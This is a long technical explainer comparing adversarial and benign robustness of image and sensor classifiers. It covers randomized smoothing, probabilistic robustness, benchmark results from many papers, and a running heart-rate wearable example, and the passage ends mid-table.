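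If a model passes, the tester can increase the noise until errors appear and then run an attack. If the attack finds an error much closer to the input than the linear formula predicts, the noise test did not detect that error.

### An attacker who tries again

Some attackers cannot search. They may have no copy of the model and no way to compute gradients, and can only submit inputs and hope. Even then, the failure rate from the noise test is not their chance of success, because they can try more than once. If every try fails the model independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

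1 − (1 − p)^N

| Failure rate per try | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 3 in a million | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3.0% |

If a model passes a thousand tests, the 3/N bound implies that its true failure rate could be as high as 0.3%. If it is, the formula gives an attacker who also makes a thousand tries a 95% probability of success.

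Attempts by separate attackers add up as if one attacker had made them all. Suppose the insurer tested a million noisy windows without a failure, and the true failure rate is three in a million. If a thousand customers each submit one randomly disturbed window every evening for a year, they make 365,000 attempts, and the chance that at least one gets through is 67%. If a customer who succeeds shares the recording, the others can reuse it instead of relying on chance.

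An attacker has to vary his tries, because an ordinary network always gives the same answer to the same input. Resubmitting a failed window achieves nothing, but a window that worked once will work again. Limits on submissions restrict only the tries that the insurer can see, and an attacker with a copy of the model at home can make millions of tries before he submits anything.

A trillion random tries against the linear model with a margin of ten standard deviations would have about a 1 in 130 billion chance of fooling it at least once. But an attacker who can compute the gradient can fool it in a single step.

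### Randomized smoothing

One well-known way to turn results in noise into a guarantee against attacks requires changing the model. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a new model from any classifier, which they call the base classifier. To classify an input, the new model makes many copies of it, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, runs them through the base classifier, and returns the class predicted most often. Other researchers had already proposed the method and proved weaker guarantees.

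Suppose that the base classifier gives class A to a share of at least *p* of all possible noisy copies, with *p* above one half. Then the majority stays with A after any change to the input with an ℓ2 norm below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The proof runs as follows, for two classes:

1. The attacker adds a change δ to the input. The whole cloud of noisy copies moves by δ.
2. All that the defender knows about the base classifier is that A wins at least a share *p* of the original cloud. Of all the classifiers for which this is true, one loses the most votes for A when the cloud moves.
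3. That classifier is linear, with its boundary at right angles to δ. After the move, it still gives A a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change.
4. This share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other classifier does at least as well.

If A has 99% of the votes, for instance, a change of length σ can lower its share to no lower than 91%. The attacker needs a change of at least 2.33σ to bring that share down to 50%.

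The small pocket of errors does no harm here, even if it is right beside the clean input, because almost none of the noisy copies that vote fall into it. To change the result, an attacker has to shift the input until half of its noisy copies fall in the error set.

R is also the largest radius that the vote shares alone can guarantee. Cohen and colleagues prove that for any change longer than R, some base classifier has the same vote shares on noisy copies of the original input but a different winner after the change. When the base classifier is linear, smoothing doesn't change its decisions, and R is the exact distance to its boundary.

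### A worked certificate

Nobody can compute *p* exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to estimate its share. The best possible result is that all 100,000 agree. With 99.9% confidence, the true share is then at least

p = 0.001^(1/100,000) = 0.99993

Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is 3.8, the certified radius is 3.8σ. With σ = 0.5, that is 1.9.

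This is the same calculation as the 3/N bound, at a higher confidence level. If the original model passes on 100,000 noisy copies, its failure rate on such copies is at most 7 in 100,000. The same result also shows that no change to the input shorter than 3.8σ alters the majority vote over noisy copies.

The number of votes needed for a certificate rises steeply with its radius. A radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ takes 24 million, even if the base classifier is right on every possible input. A defender who wants a larger radius therefore has to use stronger noise, which lowers accuracy. Cohen and colleagues report these results for ImageNet, where certified accuracy is the share of images that the voting model gets right with a certificate for at least the given radius.

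| Noise level σ | Accuracy on clean images | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

An ℓ2 change of 1.0 can alter a thousand pixels by 8 each on the 0 to 255 scale, or a single pixel by the full 255. Certified accuracies of 12% to 49% are an achievement, since guessing would be right on 0.1% of images. In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence that anyone had made work on full-size ImageNet photographs, because it treats the network as a black box, so the network can be any size.

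The base classifier has to be accurate on noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on such images because, in high dimensions, photographs with strong Gaussian noise have almost nothing in common with clean ones, and an ordinary network's training data contains nothing like them.

### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies only to the voting model. The base classifier may still have an error 0.01σ from the clean input, and an attacker can use that error if the classifier is deployed without the vote. If the wearable's maker certifies the vote over 100,000 noisy copies and then ships only the base classifier to save battery, the certificate does not cover the shipped product.

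Voting is practical in everyday use because it needs far fewer copies than certification. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, but classifying it by a vote of 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. Cohen and colleagues let the model abstain when the vote is too close to call, which happened on 12% of photographs with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. Abstaining keeps the chance of returning a class other than the true majority winner to 0.1% or less. However, an attacker can use a change slightly shorter than the certified radius to bring the vote close to a tie and make the model abstain most of the time. This would help an attacker who wants an alarm to stay silent, though not one who wants a false reading of 140.

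Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so the expected number of wrong certificates among 10,000 certified images is at most ten.

The guarantee applies to one measure of distance, the ℓ2 norm. Cohen and colleagues show that if only the vote shares are known, the set of changes that Gaussian smoothing provably resists is exactly an ℓ2 ball. They suspect that other kinds of noise would give guarantees for other norms. A slight rotation of a photograph can be a very large change in the ℓ2 norm, which the certificate does not cover.

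The insurer's threat model uses a different norm, so he has to convert its bound to ℓ2. He can set up a two-class vote by asking whether the estimate reaches 140 beats per minute, and he can add noise to the pulse channel alone, since that is the only channel the man controls. A change of 0.3 to each of 512 readings has an ℓ2 norm of 0.3 × √512, or 6.8. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the noise must have a standard deviation of at least 6.8 ÷ 3.8 = 1.8 to cover that change. The pulse signal has a standard deviation of only 1, so the noise would drown it out. A model might still answer correctly from the other five channels, but then the insurer wouldn't need the pulse sensor.

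### Robustness to most changes

Under smoothing, the standard is still that no permitted change to an input may fool the model. Robey and colleagues relax this standard. They argue that adversarial training overcompensates for rare events, and ask instead that a model be right under most permitted changes to each input.

The basic quantity is *probabilistic robustness*. For a single input *x* and a distribution of random changes δ within a set limit,

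PR(x) = P(f(x + δ) = y)

PR(x) is corruption robustness for a single input x. Robey and colleagues add a tolerance, ρ, and count an input as a success if PR(x) is at least 1 − ρ. ProbAcc(ρ) is the share of inputs that succeed. With ρ = 1%, an input succeeds if the model is right on at least 99% of the changes around it.

For accidental noise, ProbAcc is more informative than average accuracy. Suppose two heart-rate models are each right on 95% of noisy windows. The first fails on 5% of the noisy copies of every window, while the second always fails on 5% of windows and never on the others. ProbAcc(1%), the share of windows for which a model fails on at most 1% of noisy copies, is zero for the first model and 95% for the second. Measuring again will probably correct an error by the first model, but it won't help with the second, whose failures depend on the wearer's signal.

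A different compromise comes from Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, who propose a sliding scale between random and worst-case changes. As Robey and colleagues summarise it, the measure is a norm of the loss over all permitted changes:

(average of loss^q)^(1/q)

With q = 1, the score is the ordinary average loss. As q grows, large losses count for more, and in the limit the score is the largest loss, ignoring any that occur only on a set of changes with zero probability. If the loss is 1 on a millionth of the changes and 0 on the rest, the score is 0.000001 for q = 1, 0.25 for q = 10 and 0.87 for q = 100.

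A high *q* therefore makes rare errors count, but only if they are found. A plain random sample of a thousand changes will almost certainly miss an error with a probability of one in a million, and the estimated score is then zero for every *q*. Robey and colleagues object that the norm is too hard to compute efficiently during training, and that it is unclear which *q* corresponds to which degree of robustness; a tolerance of 1% is easier to interpret.

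### What the tolerance leaves to an attacker

Even a small tolerance leaves an attacker a lot of room in high dimensions. In the earlier example of a failed noise test, a linear model with 3,072 inputs errs on 1% of random changes. That model passes with ρ = 1%, but an attacker can cross its boundary with a change less than one-twentieth the size of the random ones. Even with a tolerance of one in a million, an attacker may need less than a tenth of the allowed change.

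The same geometry explains why probabilistic robustness reduces accuracy so little. Robey and colleagues analyse the best linear classifier for two classes with Gaussian data. For any tolerance above zero, the accuracy lost shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, roughly as one over its square root, but for a tolerance of exactly zero it does not shrink. They regard this as a sign that the worst-case standard is too conservative. That is a good argument for an engineer worried about accidents. If an attacker can search for errors, however, the small loss is a warning, because the model avoids a larger one only by leaving its decision boundary within the attacker's reach.

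Their experiments bear this out. Their training method draws random changes and concentrates on those with the highest losses. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 for both the random test and the attack, it gave these results, all as shares of the whole test set:

| Training | Clean accuracy | ProbAcc(1%) | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| On PGD attacks | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
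| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The new method did best on ProbAcc and kept nearly all of the clean accuracy, but its accuracy under PGD attack was below 1%. On MNIST, its accuracy under attack was 26%, compared with 94% for the model trained on PGD attacks.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*PRBench* disputes the first half of that result. Zhang and colleagues point out that ProbAcc in the earlier work also counts images that the model gets wrong even when clean, and they restrict it to those the model gets right when clean. By this measure, the PGD-trained ResNet-18 has a ProbAcc(1%) of 98.01%, compared with 94.9% for the noise-trained model and 92.56% for their version of Robey and colleagues' method. They conclude that adversarial training usually improves probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose.

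Testing only the images that a model first classified correctly makes sense for studying robustness separately from accuracy. But someone who wants the right answer despite sensor noise also cares about the images the model got wrong at the start. Multiplying each model's score by its clean accuracy accounts for those images. The noise-trained model is then reliably right on 89.4% of all images and the PGD-trained model on 82.2%, which reverses their ranking.

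Adversarial training is more accurate than training on uniform noise even under random noise, if that noise is stronger than in training. With random changes of up to 0.12, four times the original limit, the PGD-trained model is right 79.5% of the time over all images, compared with 66.4% for the model trained on uniform noise. The model trained on Gaussian noise reaches 79.6%. An engineer who expects only the noise he has measured could reasonably choose the model trained on uniform noise, and one who distrusts his measurements could choose either of the other two. Those two again differ in their accuracy under AutoAttack. Across the datasets and designs in *PRBench*, training on random changes left accuracy under strong attacks close to zero.

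The method in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, September 2026) starts from adversarial training but gives up some of its protection. It replaces PGD with a search that mixes gradient steps with random noise and penalises changes by their size instead of forbidding large ones. It also gives slightly less weight to the examples with the highest losses. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for ordinary PGD training and the second is for the new method. The random changes have a scale of 0.2, the largest tested.

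| Images and network | Right under random changes | Right under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 77.03% → 80.62% | 45.80% → 32.53% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | 79.98% → 82.19% | 46.54% → 31.94% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 46.90% → 59.78% | 22.48% → 17.50% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | 58.99% → 67.12% | 24.04% → 17.26% |

In every row, the score under random changes rises and the score under attack falls. The loss under attack seems to come from replacing the PGD search. Zhang and colleagues call this loss "nominal" and attribute it to the lower weight on extreme examples, but their own comparison does not support that explanation. The CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 scored only 32.15% under attack with the new search and no weighting, while adding the weights to ordinary PGD training left its score at 45.81%.

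They also describe raising probabilistic robustness as improving a model's "intrinsic security". That description fits an attacker who draws changes at random from the test distribution. If a window fails on 1% of such draws, he has a 95% chance of success within 300 tries, so defending against even this attacker requires a much lower failure rate than an engineer would accept for accidents. An attacker with a copy of the model can search for changes that cause failures, so the figures under PGD are the relevant ones for him. The customer who can only shake his wrist is closer to the random attacker, so probabilistic robustness is a reasonable measure for him, provided that the tester's random changes resemble what shaking does to the signal.

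## Whether the two kinds of robustness go together across models

An insurer choosing among several heart-rate models would save a lot of work if the models that scored better on benign tests were usually also harder to attack. It could then use the scores to rank the models by security, even if they didn't prove that the top model was secure. Researchers have looked for this pattern mainly among image classifiers.

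Early studies disagreed. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) tested networks on adversarial examples and on common perturbations such as blur, noise and rotation, and concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent. In the same year, Ford and colleagues found that the error rate in Gaussian noise was a good predictor of the distance to the nearest error for most of their networks. Later comparisons of many more models suggest that the answer depends heavily on how the models being compared were trained.

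### The same networks on shifted and attacked images

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, measured the same networks' accuracy under benign shift and under attack. For CIFAR-10, they took shifted images from four other photograph collections with the same ten classes and made more by applying the ImageNet-C corruptions. A network's score for shifted images weights the new photographs and the corruptions equally.

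Their main table for CIFAR-10 lists 20 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks and two trained to handle corruptions. The two corruption-trained networks come from Diffenderfer and colleagues (2021) and from *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2022). The table below compares them with three of the attack-trained networks.

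| Network | Clean images | Shifted images | Under ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption-trained, Diffenderfer and colleagues | 96.56% | 83.54% | 1.00% |
| Corruption-trained, Kireev and colleagues | 94.75% | 80.39% | 0.16% |
| Attack-trained, best on clean images | 95.23% | 79.09% | 69.50% |
| Attack-trained, best under attack | 93.25% | 76.04% | 70.76% |
| Attack-trained, worst under attack | 83.34% | 64.96% | 43.33% |

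The network from Kireev and colleagues and the attack-trained network with the best clean accuracy differ in accuracy by half a point on clean images, 1.3 points on shifted images, and 69 points under attack.

Among the 20 attack-trained networks, the benign score correlates strongly with accuracy under attack. The correlation, calculated from the published figures, is 0.88, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none. Adding the two corruption-trained networks changes it to −0.35. The 22 networks are a selection of notable models, so neither number describes image classifiers in general. But the change shows that two studies could measure the same things correctly and reach opposite conclusions because they included different networks.

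A benign test might therefore rank the insurer's candidate models correctly if every supplier had trained against the same kind of attack. But if one supplier had trained on simulated sensor faults instead, its model could come first on the benign test and last under attack.

### Clean accuracy

A classifier that is more accurate on clean images is usually more accurate on foggy ones too. It may also get more images right after an attack, because it got more right to begin with. Differences in clean accuracy can therefore produce a correlation between the two kinds of robustness across models, even if the two have nothing else in common.

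This seems to be what happened among the 20 attack-trained networks. Their accuracy on shifted images correlates at 0.995 with their accuracy on clean images, so the two scores contain almost the same information. The correlation between accuracy on shifted images and accuracy under attack is 0.88, but it falls to −0.41 when clean accuracy is held constant. With only 20 networks, the negative value could be due to chance. Still, someone who already knew these networks' clean accuracy would have had no reason to prefer the ones that did better on shifted images.

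Some benign tests are less redundant with clean accuracy. Li and colleagues reproduce Miller and colleagues' results for ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 models, in which clean accuracy accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy on brightened images but none of the variation in accuracy under Gaussian noise. For ordinary models, a noise test therefore measures something that clean accuracy does not, while a brightness test adds very little. Noise is also the corruption for which Ford and colleagues had found a geometric connection with attacks.

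Scores on a much broader set of benchmarks were weakly related to adversarial robustness. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) used 118 vision models and 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a library for comparing artificial vision with biological vision. Some benchmarks compare a model's internal activity with recordings from primate brains, and others compare its answers with people's. The "engineering" benchmarks test performance on, for example, low-contrast images and unfamiliar data, so they come closest to benign stress tests. Hoak and colleagues averaged each model's scores within each group of benchmarks and compared the averages with the model's accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard combination of attacks.

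The engineering average explained at most 27% of the variation in accuracy under attack, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. Brain recordings explained at most 13%, and human behaviour at most 7.1%. Correlations for individual engineering benchmarks ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so an average over many benign tests can hide the few that are informative.

Even the 27% may partly reflect clean accuracy. The attacks changed each colour value by at most 0.25, 0.5 or 1 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the relation with the engineering average was statistically significant only for the two smaller limits. As the limit approaches zero, accuracy under attack approaches clean accuracy. If the two scores shared little else, their relation would be expected to fade as attacks got stronger, as it did here.

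### Narrowing one layer of a network

Comparisons between existing models can't separate the effect of clean accuracy from the effects of other differences between the models. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, changed a single part of a network instead. They were studying superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the concepts have to share directions. Strengthening the evidence for "ship", for example, may also strengthen or weaken the evidence for "car" and "horse", and an attacker can exploit these side effects.

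To control the crowding, they added a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer and trained the network on CIFAR-10. Each of the ten classes can have its own direction if the layer has ten dimensions, but the classes must overlap if it has only two. They trained five networks at each width and tested them on 15 common corruptions and on PGD attacks with a limit of 2/255. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

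| Width of the layer | Clean | Corrupted | Under attack | Corrupted ÷ clean | Attacked ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% | 0.87 | 0.20 |

Accuracy on corrupted images fell by 27 points as the layer narrowed, but always stayed at about 86% of clean accuracy. The narrower layer seems to have hurt performance on corruptions only by making the network worse in general. Accuracy under attack fell by just over two points. A buyer who chose the widest network over the narrowest because of the corruption test would have gained almost no security.

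Stevinson and colleagues use the result to argue against a rival explanation of their findings, that small networks are fragile in every way. They reason that if this were right, accuracy on corruptions and accuracy under attack would have fallen together. But accuracy under attack started at only 13.8%, so it had little room to fall, which weakens the argument.

The result also fits poorly with a simple version of the paper's own theory, since more crowding did not make these classifiers much easier to attack. Robustness as a share of clean accuracy even rose slightly. Crowding had a much larger effect in an artificial task with known right answers. With two internal dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% to 11.1% as the number of classes per dimension rose from one to four. The image experiments give better evidence about the form that attacks take than about how easily they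 succeed. In the narrowest network, the side effects that successful attacks had on other classes closely followed the overlaps between those classes, with an average correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.16 in the widest.

### Contrast, fog and image frequency

Researchers can also look for a link by training the same network for one kind of robustness and measuring the other. Adversarial training improves accuracy on some corruptions but lowers it on others. Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with one trained on Gaussian noise and one trained against attacks. Both noise training and adversarial training helped with noise and with many blurs. But on the most severe contrast corruption, which washes out the image, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29%. It caused a similar loss on fog.

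Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, proposed an explanation based on frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and carry broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves change from pixel to pixel and carry fine detail. Gaussian noise has more high-frequency content than natural images do, while fog and loss of contrast mostly alter the low frequencies. If noise training and adversarial training teach a network to ignore fine detail, it must rely more on the broad patterns that fog and low contrast damage.

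In one test, they added a wave of a single frequency to each image, with an ℓ2 norm of 4, and measured the error rate at each frequency. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The two specially trained networks were much less sensitive to high frequencies but somewhat more sensitive to the lowest. In another test, with stronger random noise that contained only very low frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two.

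They also put a filter that removes high frequencies in front of a network. This made the network more robust to noise and blur and less robust to fog and contrast changes, as adversarial training does, even though the network had not been trained against an attack. This is good evidence that the frequencies a network uses affect its robustness directly, and are not merely a by-product of something else in adversarial training.

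However, Yin and colleagues report a clear failure of this explanation. They trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength at every frequency as the simulated fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, as expected, but less accurate on fog. Frequency is therefore more useful for explaining why these kinds of training reduce accuracy on some corruptions than for restoring that accuracy.

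AutoAugment had the best corruption scores in the study, although its image alterations were chosen to improve clean accuracy, not robustness to corruptions or attacks. It averaged 86% across the CIFAR-10 corruptions, compared with 83% for noise training and 81% for adversarial training.

### Overlap between benign changes and attacks

Adversarial training ought to help with a benign change that lies inside the perturbation set, because a network that withstands every change in the set withstands that one too. But a network that withstands the benign change can still fail under other changes in the set, as the noise-trained networks in *PRBench* did. The table from *OODRobustBench* is consistent with this, as corruption training gave excellent accuracy on shifted images and almost none under attack.

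Natural photographs provide an example of such overlap. The two video tests used by Taori and colleagues resemble an attack because neighbouring frames differ only slightly and only a model's worst frame counts. On one of them, YTBB-Robust, adversarially trained models were an average of 4.9 points more accurate on the worst frames than their accuracy on the central frames predicted, but still 0.7 points less accurate on the worst frames than the corresponding ordinary models.

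The size of the perturbation set also helps explain why studies disagreed for years about whether adversarial training protects against corruptions. Kireev and colleagues found that it can work well against common corruptions, but only with a suitable limit on the size of the changes. A larger limit covers more benign changes but usually lowers clean accuracy more, so the best limit for corruptions may not be the best one for security. Their own corruption-focused network is an extreme case, with 0.16% accuracy under the standard attack in *OODRobustBench*. Two developers can therefore both report "adversarial training" for networks that differ greatly in their resistance to attackers.

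The results of training on Gaussian noise also depend on the strength of the noise. Kireev and colleagues describe "sigma-overfitting", in which a network adapts to the particular standard deviation used in training and therefore does much worse on common corruptions. They say this partly explains why adversarial training did better than simple noise training.

Sensor data show the same mixture of gains and losses: in MuViS-C, adversarial training helped with tyre temperature but not with heart rate.

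Benign tests and attacks can also overlap on larger changes. Yin and colleagues found single wave patterns that raised error rates on ImageNet above 90% while people could still recognise the pictures. An attacker could add such a pattern without a copy of the model or any search. If the threat model permits these patterns, a test on them is direct evidence about attacks, but the usual small limits on each pixel exclude most patterns of that strength.

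### Fragile features as a common cause

A network might also fail under both corruption and attack for the same reason. It may, for example, rely on what Ilyas and colleagues call "nonrobust features", which are useful but imperceptible patterns that a tiny change can reverse. They traced adversarial examples to these patterns. If fog or noise destroys the same patterns, making a network rely on them less would improve both kinds of robustness.

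Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, looked for this effect in five sets of small medical images, including tissue samples, eye scans and chest X-rays. For each set, they trained one network normally and one adversarially, with a limit of 4/255. They tested both on clean images, on artificially corrupted ones, and under AutoAttack with the same limit. The scores are balanced accuracies, which weight rare and common classes equally.

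| Images | Training | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples (PathMNIST) | Ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| Eye scans (OctMNIST) | Ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Adversarial training improved accuracy on corrupted images in every set except the pneumonia chest X-rays, so in four of the five. Under AutoAttack, the ordinary networks had at most 0.04% accuracy, and the adversarially trained ones had between 57% and 74%.

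Clean accuracy went down, so it cannot explain these gains, but overlap still might. The corruptions include Gaussian noise, blur and JPEG compression, and adversarial training had already helped with noise and blur on CIFAR-10. The test sets also include contrast changes, but Mouton and colleagues report averages over all corruptions in their main results, so larger gains on other corruptions could hide a loss on contrast.

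A second experiment isolates the fragile patterns more directly. It has four steps:

1. Train a network on the original images.
2. For each image it classifies correctly, pick a random class and use an attack to make the network see that class.
3. Label the altered image with the class that the attack produced. To a doctor, the image looks unchanged and the label looks wrong.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on normal ones with their true labels.

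Only the patterns that the attack added consistently match the new labels. If the new network does better than chance on normal images, those patterns must be useful for real diagnosis. It reached 59.24% on the tissue samples, where chance is 11%, and 81.62% on the pneumonia X-rays, where chance is 50%.

On corrupted images, the accuracy of the networks trained only on fragile patterns usually fell to just above chance, though it stayed high on the X-rays. This supports a common cause for the two kinds of robustness, because on most of these datasets corruption also destroys the patterns that attacks manipulate. The evidence is not decisive, because these networks were already much less accurate on clean images, and less accurate networks often do worse under corruption too.

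The experiments used images of only 32 × 32 pixels and one type of network, and no network was trained on the corruptions. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that such training could narrow the gap. Results for the corruption-trained networks in *OODRobustBench* suggest that it might narrow the gap without making networks any more robust to adversarial attacks.

In the benchmark comparison by Hoak and colleagues, some of the strongest correlations with accuracy under attack came from tests that put an object's shape in conflict with its texture, such as a picture with the outline of one object and the surface of another. Models that relied on shape tended to resist attacks better, so relying on shape might be a common cause of both kinds of robustness on ordinary photographs. This is only a correlation, so a developer who trained a model to prefer shapes would still have to attack it to find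 out whether it had become more secure.

### Adversarial training can strengthen shortcuts

In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found that adversarial training makes models less reliable under one important kind of shift, which suggests that fragile features don't cause every failure under shift. A *spurious feature*, such as the water behind a seabird, accompanies the right answer in the training data without determining it. A *core feature*, such as the shape of the bird, determines the right answer.

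Their argument starts from a linear model with weights θ. For an attacker with limit ε, the largest squared error on an input is

(|y − f(x)| + ε‖θ‖\*)²

where ‖θ‖\* measures the size of the weights. For an ℓ2 attack it is the ℓ2 norm of the weights, for an ℓ∞ attack the sum of their absolute values, and for an ℓ1 attack the largest absolute weight. Adversarial training therefore rewards a model for keeping ‖θ‖\* small, and spreading the work over more features is one way to do that.

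A simplified heart-rate model with one feature from the pulse sensor and one from the accelerometer shows the effect. Everybody in the training data is running, so the two features always rise and fall together. The model's estimates for runners are therefore the same whether it puts a weight of 1 on the pulse feature or ½ on each feature. The table shows ‖θ‖\*, the most that an attack of size 1 can change the estimate. In the last column, the accelerometer's numbers are three times as large, so a weight of 1/6 on them contributes as much to the estimate as ½ did on the original numbers.

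| Attack | Pulse only | Both features | Both, larger acceleration numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

Using the accelerometer protects the model against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks because the attacker has to divide a limited budget between two features. An ℓ∞ attacker can change both features by the full budget, so the model gains nothing unless the accelerometer's values are larger.

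When somebody rides an exercise bike, his heart beats fast but his wrist hardly moves. The model that uses both features underestimates his heart rate, while the model that uses only the pulse gets it right. Adversarial training would push the insurer's model towards the accelerometer even more strongly than in the table, because the insurer's threat model lets the attacker change only the pulse. Such training could produce a model that the attacker cannot fool but that gets every cyclist's heart rate wrong.

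Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained image classifiers for the same effect on five benchmarks, including photographs of birds and of household objects in unusual positions. The adversarially trained models relied more on backgrounds than ordinary models did. As in the theory, the effect was larger for models trained against ℓ2 attacks than for those trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Moayeri and colleagues also showed that a spurious feature in the training data can improve accuracy under attack, as long as it is just as reliable in the test data.

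This result complicates the claim that networks fail under both attacks and distribution shifts because they rely on superficial correlations. An attacker can easily change some superficial features, such as imperceptible textures, but changing others, such as a large expanse of water, takes a bigger change than the threat model permits. Adversarial training discourages a network from using the textures but may encourage it to use the water.

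*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) derives when the trade-off should occur. It simplifies adversarial training to two stages. The first trains a linear classifier on clean data, and the second uses that classifier to alter the training data and trains a new classifier on the result. In the test data, the spurious feature agrees with the right answer only half the time, which breaks the spurious correlation. In this setup, whether the trade-off occurs depends on how strong the correlation is in the training data and which feature separates the classes more clearly.

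When the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to use than the core feature, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes made the new classifier worse on the test data. But ℓ∞ changes could improve it when the correlation was moderate, or when the correlation was strong but the core feature was easier to use. Experiments with ordinary adversarial training gave matching results. All the experiments used artificial data with two features and a linear classifier. Wang and colleagues note that it is hard to measure how separable the features are in real data, so an engineer cannot yet use the theory to predict whether adversarial training will help or harm a particular product.

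### Does robustness to attack survive a benign shift?

Testers nearly always run attacks on clean data from the same source as the training data. In deployment, the man with the modified wearable may attack while the sensor is also drifting. Li and colleagues tested this combination on images. They shifted the images and then ran the kind of attack each network had been trained to resist. The study covered 706 networks and about 60,700 evaluations.

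On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack fell by an average of 18 percentage points for networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks and 20 points for those trained against ℓ2 attacks. On ImageNet, with ℓ∞ attacks, it fell by 27 points. The CIFAR-10 drops were especially large for fog (30 points) and contrast (32 points), the same corruptions on which adversarial training had lowered ordinary accuracy.

Part of this loss is a loss of accuracy, since the model already misclassifies some foggy images without an attack. But the images it still classifies correctly also become easier to attack. The CIFAR-10 network that did best under attack withstood attacks on 76% of the clean images it classified correctly and 59% of the shifted ones.

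The ranking of the networks changed much less than their scores. For CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks, straight lines fit the results almost perfectly:

Under attack on corrupted images ≈ 0.79 × (under attack on clean images) − 4.2

Under attack on new photographs ≈ 0.64 × (under attack on clean images) − 6.3

A network with 60% accuracy under attack on clean images would be expected to keep about 43% on corrupted images and 32% on new photographs. Testing under attack on clean images is therefore a good way to choose among attack-trained networks even if the images will later shift, but the score overestimates their accuracy under attack on the shifted images.

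Li and colleagues also extended the lines to estimate the limits of current methods. For ImageNet, they predict that accuracy under attack on shifted images will not exceed about 43%. The estimate holds only if future networks follow the same line, and networks trained with a new method might not.

Some existing networks depart from the line. One network by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli had an accuracy of 61% under attack on clean images. Adding Gaussian noise to the images before the attack lowered this by 46 points, compared with an average loss of 9 points for that shift. Networks trained with AutoAugment, which had done well on corruptions, had the same problem to a lesser degree. Measuring how robust a particular model is in noisy conditions therefore requires attacking that model on noisy inputs.

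### Detecting attacks as a shift

Attacks change the distribution of inputs, so a defender might try to detect them with the statistical tests used for other shifts. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones. It compares the network's internal features, the numbers the network computes just before its answer, rather than the pixels themselves.

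The method combines a measure of how widely the batch's features are spread out with a measure of how much each image's features vary when the defender adds a little Gaussian noise. Attacked images often lie close to a decision boundary, so their features may respond less steadily to the noise. To set the alarm threshold, the defender pools the batch with the reference images, repeatedly divides them at random, and records how large a difference arises by chance each time. The threshold is the value that only 5% of these differences exceed.

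Zhou and colleagues tested an attacker who adapted to the detector by searching for changes that would both fool the classifier and make the detector's measurements look normal. The table gives the share of attacked batches that set off the alarm on CIFAR-10, for attacks with a limit of 4/255.

| Measurement | Ordinary attack, 10 images | Adapted attack, 10 images | Adapted attack, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
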